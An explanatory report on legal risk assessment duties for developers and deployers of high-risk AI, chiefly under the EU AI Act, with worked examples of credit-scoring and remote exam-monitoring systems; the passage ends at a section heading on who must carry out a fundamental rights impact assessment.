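# Risk Assessment Duties for Developers and Deployers of High-Risk AI

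## What risk assessment duties ask of developers and deployers

Risk assessment duties are legal obligations on organisations that build or use AI systems for decisions with large effects on people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. These organisations must work out in advance what harm the system could foreseeably cause, reduce what they can, and keep a record that a regulator, a court or sometimes the public can read later. The EU AI Act contains such duties, though the EU has postponed the main ones to December 2027 and August 2028. Colorado passed a version in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Older laws on data protection and product safety contain similar duties.

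Assessing risk is difficult largely because two organisations are usually involved and each knows only part of what is needed. For example, a bank might buy a credit-scoring system, which uses applicants' financial histories to estimate how likely they are to repay. The seller knows how it built the model, which past loans it used for training, and which applicants the model scored inaccurately in testing. It does not know who applies to this bank, where the bank will set the cut-off score, or whether loan officers will question low scores or simply accept them. The bank knows these things or could find them out, but it may know almost nothing about how the model works.

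In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, US banking regulators accept that a bank may never receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. They still expect the bank to understand the product's design and development data, validate the product, and keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes. That comparison partly makes up for not having the code, but it can't show which loan refusals were mistakes, because the applicants whom the bank turned down never had a loan to repay.

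The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators aim it mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. The accompanying notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The regulators' concern is narrower than that of the AI laws, because by "model risk" they mean adverse financial consequences. A bank that wrongly refuses an applicant loses only the profit on one loan, even though the applicant may lose a house as a result.

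### Basic terms

The credit-scoring company is a developer (a "provider" in the EU AI Act), the party that builds an AI system, or substantially changes it, and supplies it to others. The bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work. One organisation can be both. A bank that retrains the model on its own loans may have changed it enough to take on a developer's duties, though each law sets its own threshold.

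A high-risk AI system is one that a law subjects to stricter duties because of how it is used. A system's technical sophistication is a poor guide to its risk. For example, OCC (2026), in a framework for bank examiners, says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) notes that some international standards also count a chance of gain as "risk", but the laws in question are about harm. A mitigation is a measure that lowers the probability or the severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation.

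Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people apply to the bank each year and the system wrongly refuses 3% of them, or 300. The bank then has a loan officer re-examine every application just below the cut-off, and the officer approves 200 of the 300. This review is a mitigation that cuts the probability of a wrongful refusal to 1%. A quick way to correct bad data and reapply would also be a mitigation, but it would reduce the severity of a wrongful refusal. The remaining 100 people are the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether the bank can accept it. That risk may be concentrated in one group. If 80 of the 100 come from a group of 800 recent immigrants with short credit histories, the rate for that group is 10%.

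### Foreseeability

The duty covers risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable, not every harm that later occurs. A risk is known if, for example, the seller's own tests showed that the model does worse on short credit histories. A risk is reasonably foreseeable if a careful party in the same position would have anticipated it, whether or not this party did. For example, loan officers under time pressure tend to stop questioning scores, and a bank should anticipate that. The duty does not cover risks that no careful party would have foreseen at the time. A company building a credit model in 2018 could hardly have planned for governments pausing repayments on huge numbers of loans in 2020, which changed what a missed payment meant. A company building one today should account for that possibility because it has happened before.

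The law holds developers and deployers to what a careful party "in the same position" would foresee. If a developer answered only for the risks it had noticed, it could reduce its duties by testing less. The standard also depends on what a party is placed to learn. A seller with two hundred bank customers is expected to foresee more than any one of those banks, because it hears about failures that a single bank would not notice.

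Foreseeability also covers misuse. A system's intended purpose is the use the developer designs, describes and markets it for. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, it would be reasonably foreseeable misuse if the bank's property arm started screening tenants with the credit score.

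Barrett and colleagues set out a procedure for identifying uses of a system other than the intended one. A team brainstorms such uses, looks at how competitors' customers use similar products, and applies computer security methods such as red-teaming, in which staff act as attackers. It brings in people from security, operations and user research, and repeats the exercise at each major stage of the system's life or at set intervals, such as yearly. The team then decides whether to allow each use, forbid it or attach controls. This procedure works tolerably well for a credit-scoring system. For a general-purpose model, the list of possible uses is open-ended, so it is much harder to say where a careful party would have stopped looking.

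### Control

A party can foresee a harm without being able to do much about it. Control is the practical ability to change a risk, and the credit-scoring company and the bank have different kinds of control.

| Means of changing a risk | Credit-scoring company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chooses the model and what it predicts; can remove an input that stands in for ethnicity | Little, unless it orders a custom version |
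| Data | Chooses the past loans from which the model learns | Supplies applicants' records and can correct errors in them |
| Instructions | Writes them, including warnings about weak spots | Decides whether staff follow them |
| Settings | Fixes the defaults and what customers may alter | Sets the cut-off score and the types of loan |
| Staffing | Can only specify the training that users need | Trains loan officers and gives them time and authority to overrule a score |
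| Refusal | Can decline to sell for a given use | Can decline to buy, or stop using the system |

Most of these rows involve both the developer and the deployer. The company cannot make a loan officer question a score, but it can design a screen that shows how uncertain the score is. The bank can exclude applicants with short histories from automatic refusal, even though it cannot retrain the model. Either party can often warn the other about a risk that only the other can remove.

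This limit is open to abuse. A bank might sign a contract without asking for the test results, then plead that it had no access to them. Control therefore has to include what a party could reasonably have bargained for, or careless buyers would have a smaller duty. Who ought to bear a risk that both parties could reduce is a separate question, and even specialists have not settled how to divide responsibility in practice. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still listed clarifying responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as future work on AI incidents.

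### The common steps

Across different laws and standards, the work follows roughly the same sequence. For the bank it would look like this:

1. Describe the use: which loans, what the score decides, what staff do with it.
2. Identify the people whom it affects, including those who never deal with the bank directly, such as an applicant's family.
3. List the harms, including those from misuse and from plain breakdown.
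4. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, group by group where the data allow.
5. Mitigate, starting with the worst.
6. Judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, and if it is not, change the plan or drop it.
7. Record the reasoning and who approved it.
8. Monitor what happens once real applicants go through the system.
9. Repeat on a schedule, and whenever the system, the applicants or the use changes.

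The International Organization for Standardization's standard on AI impact assessment (ISO, 2025) includes much the same tasks and adds two that are easy to skip: allocating responsibility for each part of the work, and setting thresholds in advance for sensitive and restricted uses. Setting thresholds early matters because judging residual risk is the one step that no method can settle. A bank that decides how much risk to tolerate only after it has paid for the system will probably accept more than it would have beforehand.

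Developers and deployers go through these steps at different scales. A developer typically runs a risk management system, a continuing process of finding, estimating, reducing and re-checking risks over the product's life and across all its customers. The developer uses the results to change the product, for example by retraining the model or blocking a function, and includes them in the instructions. A deployer typically writes an impact assessment, an analysis of how one particular use may affect people and what the organisation will do about it. A developer with two hundred bank customers could run a single risk management system, but each bank would still need its own assessment because similar models may present different risks at different banks, as the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies observe.

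Each process depends on information from the other. The bank needs either the seller's test results or enough cases of its own to estimate the error rate for applicants with short credit histories. The seller will learn that loan officers approve scores without reading them only if a bank tells it.

### Where impact assessment comes from

The idea of requiring risk assessments is half a century older than the AI laws. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) required US federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their projects in environmental impact statements. The Supreme Court described this duty as "purely procedural", according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. An agency must study the harm, but it may then go ahead with the project anyway.

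NEPA has also produced an unusually clear ruling on control. A federal board had approved a railroad line, and an appeals court faulted it for studying too little of the upstream oil drilling and downstream refining, which the court considered reasonably foreseeable effects. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court of the United States disagreed, 8–0. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) summarises the ruling as holding that an agency need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or space, or outside its control. An effect can thus be foreseeable and still fall outside the duty. This reasoning, if applied directly to AI, might excuse the credit-scoring company from asking what loan officers do with its scores. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the company shapes that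 behaviour through its instructions and screen design, while the railroad board had no comparable control over oil wells.

Privacy specialists borrowed the environmental model in the 1990s. Roger Clarke traces the privacy impact assessment to the environmental statement and to "technology assessment", which an office of the US Congress practised from 1972 to 1995. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) extended the model to algorithms, proposing that public agencies assess automated decision systems before acquiring them. Agencies would publish their self-assessments, take public comments, give outside researchers access and let people challenge an inadequate assessment.

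The authors wanted this to apply regardless of how an agency acquired a system. They had in mind the data company Palantir, which had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, making it less visible to the city council. Their expectations were modest. Environmental statements had by no means solved environmental degradation, they wrote, but were credited with making agencies more sensitive to it and informing the public.

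Canada's government was developing its own algorithmic impact assessment at the same time. In the proposal *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, government lawyer Corriveau presented it partly as a way to keep public trust, citing a 2018 poll in which only 30% of Canadians found it acceptable for algorithms to decide who gets government support. Federal agencies have had to complete the assessment since April 2019, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), and officials have since revised its questions and scoring. A 2019 US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have extended impact assessment to companies with many users, as *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* recounts.

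The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* uses a questionnaire to score a project's risk. As of May 2026, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the 169 possible risk points, places the project at one of four levels, which determines the safeguards the department must put in place. For example, a project with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is level III, "high impact". Earning 62 mitigation points would lower its score to 48%, which is level II, but earning 61 would not lower it.

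Departments complete the form at the start of design and again before launch, then publish the final result. They also update it on a schedule because, as the government concedes, risks are difficult to anticipate fully during development. The form tells staff to pick the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, which is hard to reconcile with the careful-party test. This is prudent for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it makes a project look safer when staff lack information.

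### The NIST and ISO frameworks

Whether or not the law requires a risk assessment method, organisations that want one mostly use a few voluntary documents. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) groups the work into four functions: govern (set policies and roles), map (identify risks in context), measure, and manage (decide which risks to avoid, reduce or accept). It is for developers and deployers in any sector.

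NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework. Under a July 2025 White House plan, it is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Version 1.0 treats managing harmful bias as part of trustworthy AI. It is unclear how much of that will survive, which matters for uses such as credit scoring. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a 2024 supplement on generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for one on critical infrastructure. The US government has also begun to call AI "super intelligence", but NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated in September 2026, still uses the framework's old name.

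ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside body can assess whether the organisation conforms to it. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on carrying out an impact assessment for a particular system. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes it jointly with ISO, dates it to 28 May 2025 and says it is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI (IEC, 2025). ISO (2025) lists that first edition as the published version.

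None of these documents is legally binding by itself, but they can acquire legal weight. Barrett and colleagues argue that insurers and courts may come to expect reasonable use of NIST's guidance as part of due care. The documents may also affect what counts as foreseeable. Once a public body has described a type of failure in a free document, a developer or a bank will find it harder to claim that a careful party could not have anticipated it.

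## The developer's risk management system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns much of this voluntary method into law. Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to set up a risk management system, document it and keep it running for the AI system's whole life. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act moved the starting date but did not change the duty. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 9* marks no changes from those amendments.

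### How a system becomes high-risk

Under *Article 6*, in the European Commission's edition, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. First, it may be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU product law listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. It is then high-risk if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Second, it may have a use listed in Annex III. Examples in Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* include exam grading, CV sifting, credit scoring, welfare eligibility and risk assessment of asylum seekers.

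The July 2026 amendments narrowed the product route. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, explains that AI has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that merely makes a product more convenient or efficient has no such function. It can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone, according to the amended definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

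Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. The developer decides whether the exception applies and must document why. It never applies to a system that profiles people. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' notes, explains that a human check on the output does not change the classification, which depends on the system's purpose and area of use.

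### What Article 9 requires

Article 9(2) sets out four steps, which the developer repeats throughout the system's life:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in the data the developer collects after the system goes on the market.
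4. Adopt measures to address the risks from step 1.

Article 9 is unusual in requiring developers to estimate risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy, in the same way that product safety engineers have long estimated the chance that a machine will injure someone.

Article 9(5) puts the measures in order. The developer must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The order makes sense because a design change protects people at every customer, while a warning protects them only if somebody reads it and acts on it. When choosing measures, the developer has to consider the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer and the setting in which the deployer will probably use the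 system, so it cannot design for attentive experts if the users will be overworked staff.

The developer must also test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. The tests help the developer choose between risk management measures and show whether the system performs consistently. The developer may run them in real-world conditions, under separate rules. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must be acceptable.

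### An exam-monitoring system

A hypothetical company develops software that watches candidates through their webcams during remote exams and flags suspected cheating to the university. Annex III covers software that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests, so the system is high-risk. The exception in Article 6(3) is probably unavailable, because judging a person's behaviour from video is likely to count as profiling.

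The company first identifies the risks. The most obvious is that the system flags an honest candidate, who may then lose a grade or face a misconduct hearing. The software treats looking away from the screen as suspicious, and some candidates do that because of a tic disorder or poor eyesight. Article 9(9) requires the company to consider whether the system is likely to harm under-18s or other vulnerable groups, so it has to assess the risks to these candidates separately. Other risks include the intrusion of filming someone's bedroom and the stress of being watched.

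Before testing, the company sets three thresholds. The system may wrongly flag at most 0.5% of honest candidates overall and at most 1% of any group, and it must catch at least 60% of cheats. The company then runs mock exams with 10,000 candidates whom human invigilators watch closely and judge to be honest, plus 200 volunteers asked to cheat. Of the honest candidates, 500 have a condition that affects where they look.

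| Stage | False flags among the 500 | False flags among the other 9,500 | All false flags | Cheats caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 30 (6%) | 70 (0.7%) | 100 (1%) | 160 |
| After redesign | 10 (2%) | 30 (0.3%) | 40 (0.4%) | 140 |
| With an added control | 4 (0.8%) | 30 (0.3%) | 34 (0.34%) | 138 |

The first version wrongly flags 1% of honest candidates and fails. The company redesigns the software so that looking away triggers a flag only when there is another sign, such as a second voice in the room. That brings the overall rate within the threshold, but the rate for the 500 is still twice the limit. The company therefore adds a control, a setting that switches off gaze analysis for candidates with approved exam adjustments. The system now meets all three thresholds, although it catches 22 fewer cheats than before.

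Next, the company tells universities the error rates and who is most at risk of a false flag, and instructs staff to watch the recording before they act. If staff who do this clear 24 of the 34 honest candidates, the other ten face a hearing. The company measured the 34, but it can only forecast the ten, because that number depends on how carefully universities work.

Passing the test with four false flags among 500 people is weak evidence that the true rate is below 1%, because a system with a true rate of 1.8% would produce four or fewer about one time in twenty. A careful developer would either test more people in this group or decide beforehand how confident it needs to be. Article 9 does not set a sample size or a confidence level.

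The share of flags that are wrong also varies between universities. If 200 people cheat for every 10,000 who don't, about one flag in five falls on an honest candidate. If only 50 cheat, about half do. The company cannot know how common cheating is at each university, so its instructions should show universities how to work out this share themselves. Otherwise a lecturer may take "0.34% false flags" to mean that a flag is almost certainly right.

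The residual risk is 34 false flags per 10,000 honest candidates and their consequences, plus the intrusion and the stress. The company must judge this risk acceptable or keep working to reduce it. Because the company had set thresholds in advance, it could not settle for the first result, but it also chose those thresholds itself. If it had started with limits of 1.5% overall and 7% for any group, the first version would have passed. The only limit Article 9(8) places on this choice is that the thresholds be appropriate to the intended purpose.

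### Whether developers must reduce the risks of misuse

Article 9 is unclear about whether the developer must take measures against the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The developer must estimate and evaluate those risks, but Article 9(2)(d) requires measures only against the risks from step 1, which are those of intended use. Article 9(5)(a) refers more broadly to risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", and paragraph 2 includes misuse.

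Suppose a busy lecturer fails a candidate without watching the recording. This is misuse, because the instructions forbid it, and the company could easily have foreseen it. If the duty to take measures covers only intended use, the company must estimate how often this will happen and warn against it, but it can leave the product unchanged. If the duty also covers misuse, the company must make the mistake harder as far as is technically feasible, for instance by locking the button that reports a candidate until someone has played the clip.

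The text offers reasonable support for limiting the required measures to risks from intended use. Article 9(5) describes how to choose the measures that Article 9(2)(d) requires, so it would be an odd place to broaden that requirement. A risk that must be both "identified and evaluated" also has to go through step 1, because no other step mentions identification.

The case for including misuse is stronger, though. Article 9(5) requires the system's overall residual risk to be acceptable and makes no exception for risk from misuse. *Recital 65*, in the European Commission's edition, describes mitigating foreseeable risks in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The narrower duty would also give developers an incentive to add rules to the manual, because each new rule would turn a risk of intended use, which they must reduce, into a risk of misuse, which they would only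 have to describe.

Under Recital 65, developers need not give a system additional training specifically to deal with foreseeable misuse, although the legislators encourage them to consider it. Recitals help courts interpret the law but do not create duties by themselves. This concession makes little difference to the exam software, since locking a button requires no retraining. It could matter more for a system built on a large language model, because such a model learns to refuse harmful requests largely through training. Its developer would have to rely on filters, access limits and warnings, or retrain it voluntarily.

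### Risks the developer cannot reduce

Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that the developer can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development or design, or by providing adequate technical information. This limit, based on the developer's control, is comparable to the one in the US Supreme Court's railroad ruling.

The limit in Article 9(3) leaves most known risks within the developer's duty, because a clear warning in the technical information makes most of them at least slightly smaller. The duty also covers risks that design can reduce, such as careless review in the exam example, since the exam company designs the screen that the lecturer sees. Article 9(3) doesn't excuse developers from looking for risks, because they have to identify a risk before they can tell whether design would help.

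Most of what falls outside the developer's risk management system concerns the institution that uses the AI. The company has no say in how many staff the university assigns to review flags, what penalty the university imposes, or whether a student can appeal. Nor does the company decide whether the university should film students at home when it could hire an exam hall. The deployer is responsible for these matters. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the AI system and monitor how it works, and Article 27 requires some deployers to assess its impact on fundamental rights.

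Some risks may be nobody's responsibility. If twenty universities use the software and several check applicants against one another's misconduct records, a single false flag could lead to many rejections for the same student. Each university sees only its own cases. The company might notice the pattern in its monitoring data, but it could argue that no redesign would stop universities from sharing records. It should at least have to warn them, since Article 9(3) includes technical information as a means of addressing risks, but a warning would not oblige the universities to act together.

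A literal reading also produces an odd result for the worst risks. If no design change or warning can reduce a serious risk, Article 9(3) seems to exclude it from the whole Article, including the judgement on residual risk. The developer would have to deal with moderate risks but could ignore a serious one that it cannot reduce. Teichmann reaches the more sensible conclusion that nobody should deploy a high-risk system if state-of-the-art measures cannot bring its risk down to an acceptable level. That fits the purpose of Article 9(5) better, but it requires reading Article 9(3) to mean that the developer must still include risks it cannot reduce when it judges residual risk. No court has settled the point, because the duty does not yet apply.

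### When a deployer becomes the developer

The division of work between company and university holds only while each keeps to its role. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's edition, a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party takes on the developer's duties, including Article 9, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently;
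- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the developer did not foresee or plan for in its initial conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also affect compliance or alter the purpose for which the developer assessed the system. Suppose the university retrains the exam software on its own recordings. If the company planned for customers to do this and assessed the effects, the university remains a deployer. If the company did not, and retraining raises the error rate for disabled candidates, the university has probably replaced the company as the developer of that version.

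This could leave the university with duties it cannot fulfil. It has never seen the original test data, and few universities could find 10,000 people for mock exams. The July 2026 version of Article 25 therefore requires the original developer, where relevant, to supply technical documentation detailed enough to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. For the university, the most useful information might be a line about candidates who look away from the screen. The original developer can still invoke trade secret protection, so there will be arguments about how much detail is enough.

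A developer can opt out of these duties by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The opt-out makes sense only for a system that is not already high-risk, such as ordinary video-meeting software, and not for one that is, such as exam-monitoring software. If the video-meeting company opts out and a university then turns the software into an exam monitor, the university owes the full Article 9 duty without any right to the company's documentation. This is fair to the company, which never sought the risk, but hard on students, because the university must assess the risk while knowing little about the system.

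Article 25(4) applies when someone supplies a model, tool, service or component that becomes part of a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's developer must specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

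The paragraph has no opt-out, but it does not require suppliers to do business, so a large model company can refuse to sell for high-risk uses. A small developer that has already built on the model would then have to switch suppliers or breach the Act by going ahead without the information it needs.

### General-purpose models and agents

These rules matter most for general-purpose AI, which has no single intended purpose. An agent that can watch video, read files and send emails can monitor an exam if asked, which raises the question of who has to carry out the risk management.

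Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends heavily on how its developer describes it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system presented as broadly applicable, without consistent limits, as having high-risk uses among its intended purposes, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Banning a use in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's marketing or examples promote it. The limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all of the developer's materials.

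Suppose the agent's terms forbid exam monitoring but its website shows a teacher using it to check exam recordings. In the Commission's view, the agent is a high-risk system, and its developer must comply with all of Article 9. If the company instead forbids exam monitoring in all its materials and doesn't promote any similar use, a university that sets up the agent as an exam monitor changes its intended purpose and becomes the developer. The company could then also rely on the opt-out and decline to share its documentation.

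The Commission's approach stops companies from advertising a use while disclaiming it in the small print. But it also gives them a good reason to forbid every use in Annex III. The alternative, which few companies would choose, is to identify, test for and reduce the risks of using a single product for hiring, lending, policing, exams and the other listed purposes, with thresholds suited to each. If most companies forbid these uses, the risk assessment moves to deployers, who cannot retrain the model and may have no right to its test results.

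The line between misuse and a change of purpose is also unclear. Suppose a lecturer, on her own initiative, asks the agent to check one exam recording for signs of cheating. She might have misused a general-purpose tool, or her university might have unknowingly become a developer of high-risk AI. The answer is easier when a system is already high-risk, because using it for the wrong purpose without altering it is misuse, which its developer should have anticipated. If the system was not high-risk, the same conduct may transfer all the developer's duties to the user's employer.

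The guidelines may change, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be the natural place to address the lecturer's case.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Article 9(5) requires that residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice, it will usually be the developer, which also carries out its own conformity assessment for most Annex III uses, including education. National authorities can intervene later.

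Developers had hoped for more guidance from a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, the law presumes that a system that conforms to it meets the matching requirements of the Act. The standard on risk management exists only as a draft by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228.

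The draft covers the same ground as Article 9 in more detail, from identifying hazards to keeping a risk management file, and takes some of its vocabulary from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. It requires the developer to adopt a policy and objective criteria for acceptable risk, with separate procedures for individual risks and for overall residual risk. But it does not specify acceptable levels, so the developer evaluates its own product against criteria it has set itself. An exam-monitoring company could follow the whole process and still choose 7% as its limit for disabled candidates, if it could cite evidence for the choice.

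Teichmann notes that the Act, too, has no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusions on privacy. He proposes a principle from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which developers should keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. Suppose removing gaze analysis entirely would cut false flags from 34 to 15 but also cut the number of cheats caught from 138 to 80. Under this principle, the company might reasonably keep it.

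It is less clear that Article 9 allows this. Article 9(5)(a) requires the developer to reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible", and removing a feature is nearly always feasible. The developer must have some room for balancing, because Article 9(3) covers risks it can *reasonably* mitigate and Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance". Without that room, the company would have to keep removing features until the software did nothing. But it is unclear how much weight the company may give to cost or its customers' convenience.

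A deeper objection is that the company earns money from the software and the university saves on invigilators, while the 34 honest candidates bear most of the harm. Someone injured by a machine is in a similar position, but the harm to these candidates may also violate a right. European courts ask whether an interference with a right is necessary and proportionate, including whether a less intrusive method would do. For remote exams, that method might be to rent a hall, which a company that sells webcam monitoring is badly placed to recommend. The draft standard has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but the annex is informative, so developers need not follow it.

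Developers can fairly argue that they know their systems best and that a single legal limit would be far too strict for some uses and far too loose for others. A missed tumour, for example, is far more serious than a false flag that a lecturer clears in two minutes. Teichmann accepts that developers must make some of these choices, but he expects standards bodies and regulators to work out metrics and acceptable levels over time, and he regards the balancing as partly political and ethical. The draft standard does not set these metrics or levels. Authorities could set limits for particular uses once they have seen enough cases, but by then developers' own criteria may have become the norm. An easier improvement would be to require developers to publish their criteria. Recital 65 goes only part of the way, calling for developers to document their choices and, "when relevant", involve outside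 experts and stakeholders.

The secrecy of the standards process makes this harder to resolve. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about it to the European Ombudsman (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The public had no access to the agendas and minutes of the committee that drafts the AI standards. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called the issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. Her inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission (2026) reply. But she asked the Commission to make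 the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The delay

The missing standards are also one reason why Article 9 does not yet apply. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extension to August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

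The draft risk management standard has reached public comment. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice of the draft from the German standards body DIN, gave 11 November 2026 as the closing date. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced an exceptional procedure that lets an AI standard skip its final vote if the comment round goes well. Any comments are then left for the next version. If the risk management standard takes this route, objections to letting developers set their own criteria will not change the first edition. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will still check the text against the Act before the law's presumption of conformity can apply.

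The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It moved the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators said they did this mainly because the standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They added that they did not intend to lower the level of protection.

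European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) objected to the postponement, which leaves people waiting longer for protection. The content of Article 9 is intact, as the legislators say, but for sixteen more months a company can sell the first version of the exam software, with its 6% error rate for disabled candidates, without breaching Article 9. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply, but they do not require the company to run the Article 9 risk management process before it sells the software.

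The delay may also have a lasting effect, because high-risk systems on the market before a cut-off date are generally exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly. The Commission's draft guidelines, which predate the amending regulation, put the cut-off at 2 August 2026. If the cut-off moves with the new starting dates, systems launched in the meantime will be exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private university could keep using an unchanged exam-monitoring system for much longer.

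Companies could use the extra time to prepare. Article 9 is clear enough for a developer to start identifying risks and testing for them now, and a standard that lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable will not settle the hardest question. The delay is a better reason for missing paperwork than for not knowing how often a product falsely accuses people.

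## The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment under the EU AI Act

Much of the harm a high-risk system can do depends on the organisation using it, and the EU AI Act gives that organisation its own duties. Article 26 applies to every deployer of a high-risk system and mostly governs day-to-day use. Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use the system. For the uses listed in Annex III, both sets of duties now start on 2 December 2027.

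### What every deployer must do

The European Parliament and Council left Article 26 alone when they amended the Act in July 2026. Its main duties are to:

- use the system according to the developer's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that the deployer controls that data;
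- monitor the system, and if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if the deployer controls them;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or supports decisions about them.

The Act limits the deployer's duties on input data and logs to those it controls. A bank that enters applicants' incomes into a credit-scoring system must check that the figures are relevant. It has no such duty for records that the developer pulls from a credit bureau without the bank's involvement, but it must still act if its monitoring shows that those records are causing harm.

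Article 26 lightens the monitoring duty for banks and other financial institutions by treating it as met if they follow the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Like the American guidance on model risk, those rules mainly protect the bank rather than its applicants.

The July 2026 amendments softened a more general duty on staff knowledge. Under the new Article 4, deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent, so a bank can't justify having an untrained loan officer oversee one by pointing to an online course it offered all staff.

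Other articles add to these duties. According to a 2024 summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, public authorities must register their use of a system in an EU database and may not use an unregistered one, with some exceptions for critical infrastructure. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in it. The purpose of the FRIA is to make deployers work out beforehand whom their use of a system might harm, which none of these other duties requires.

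### Who must carry out an assessment

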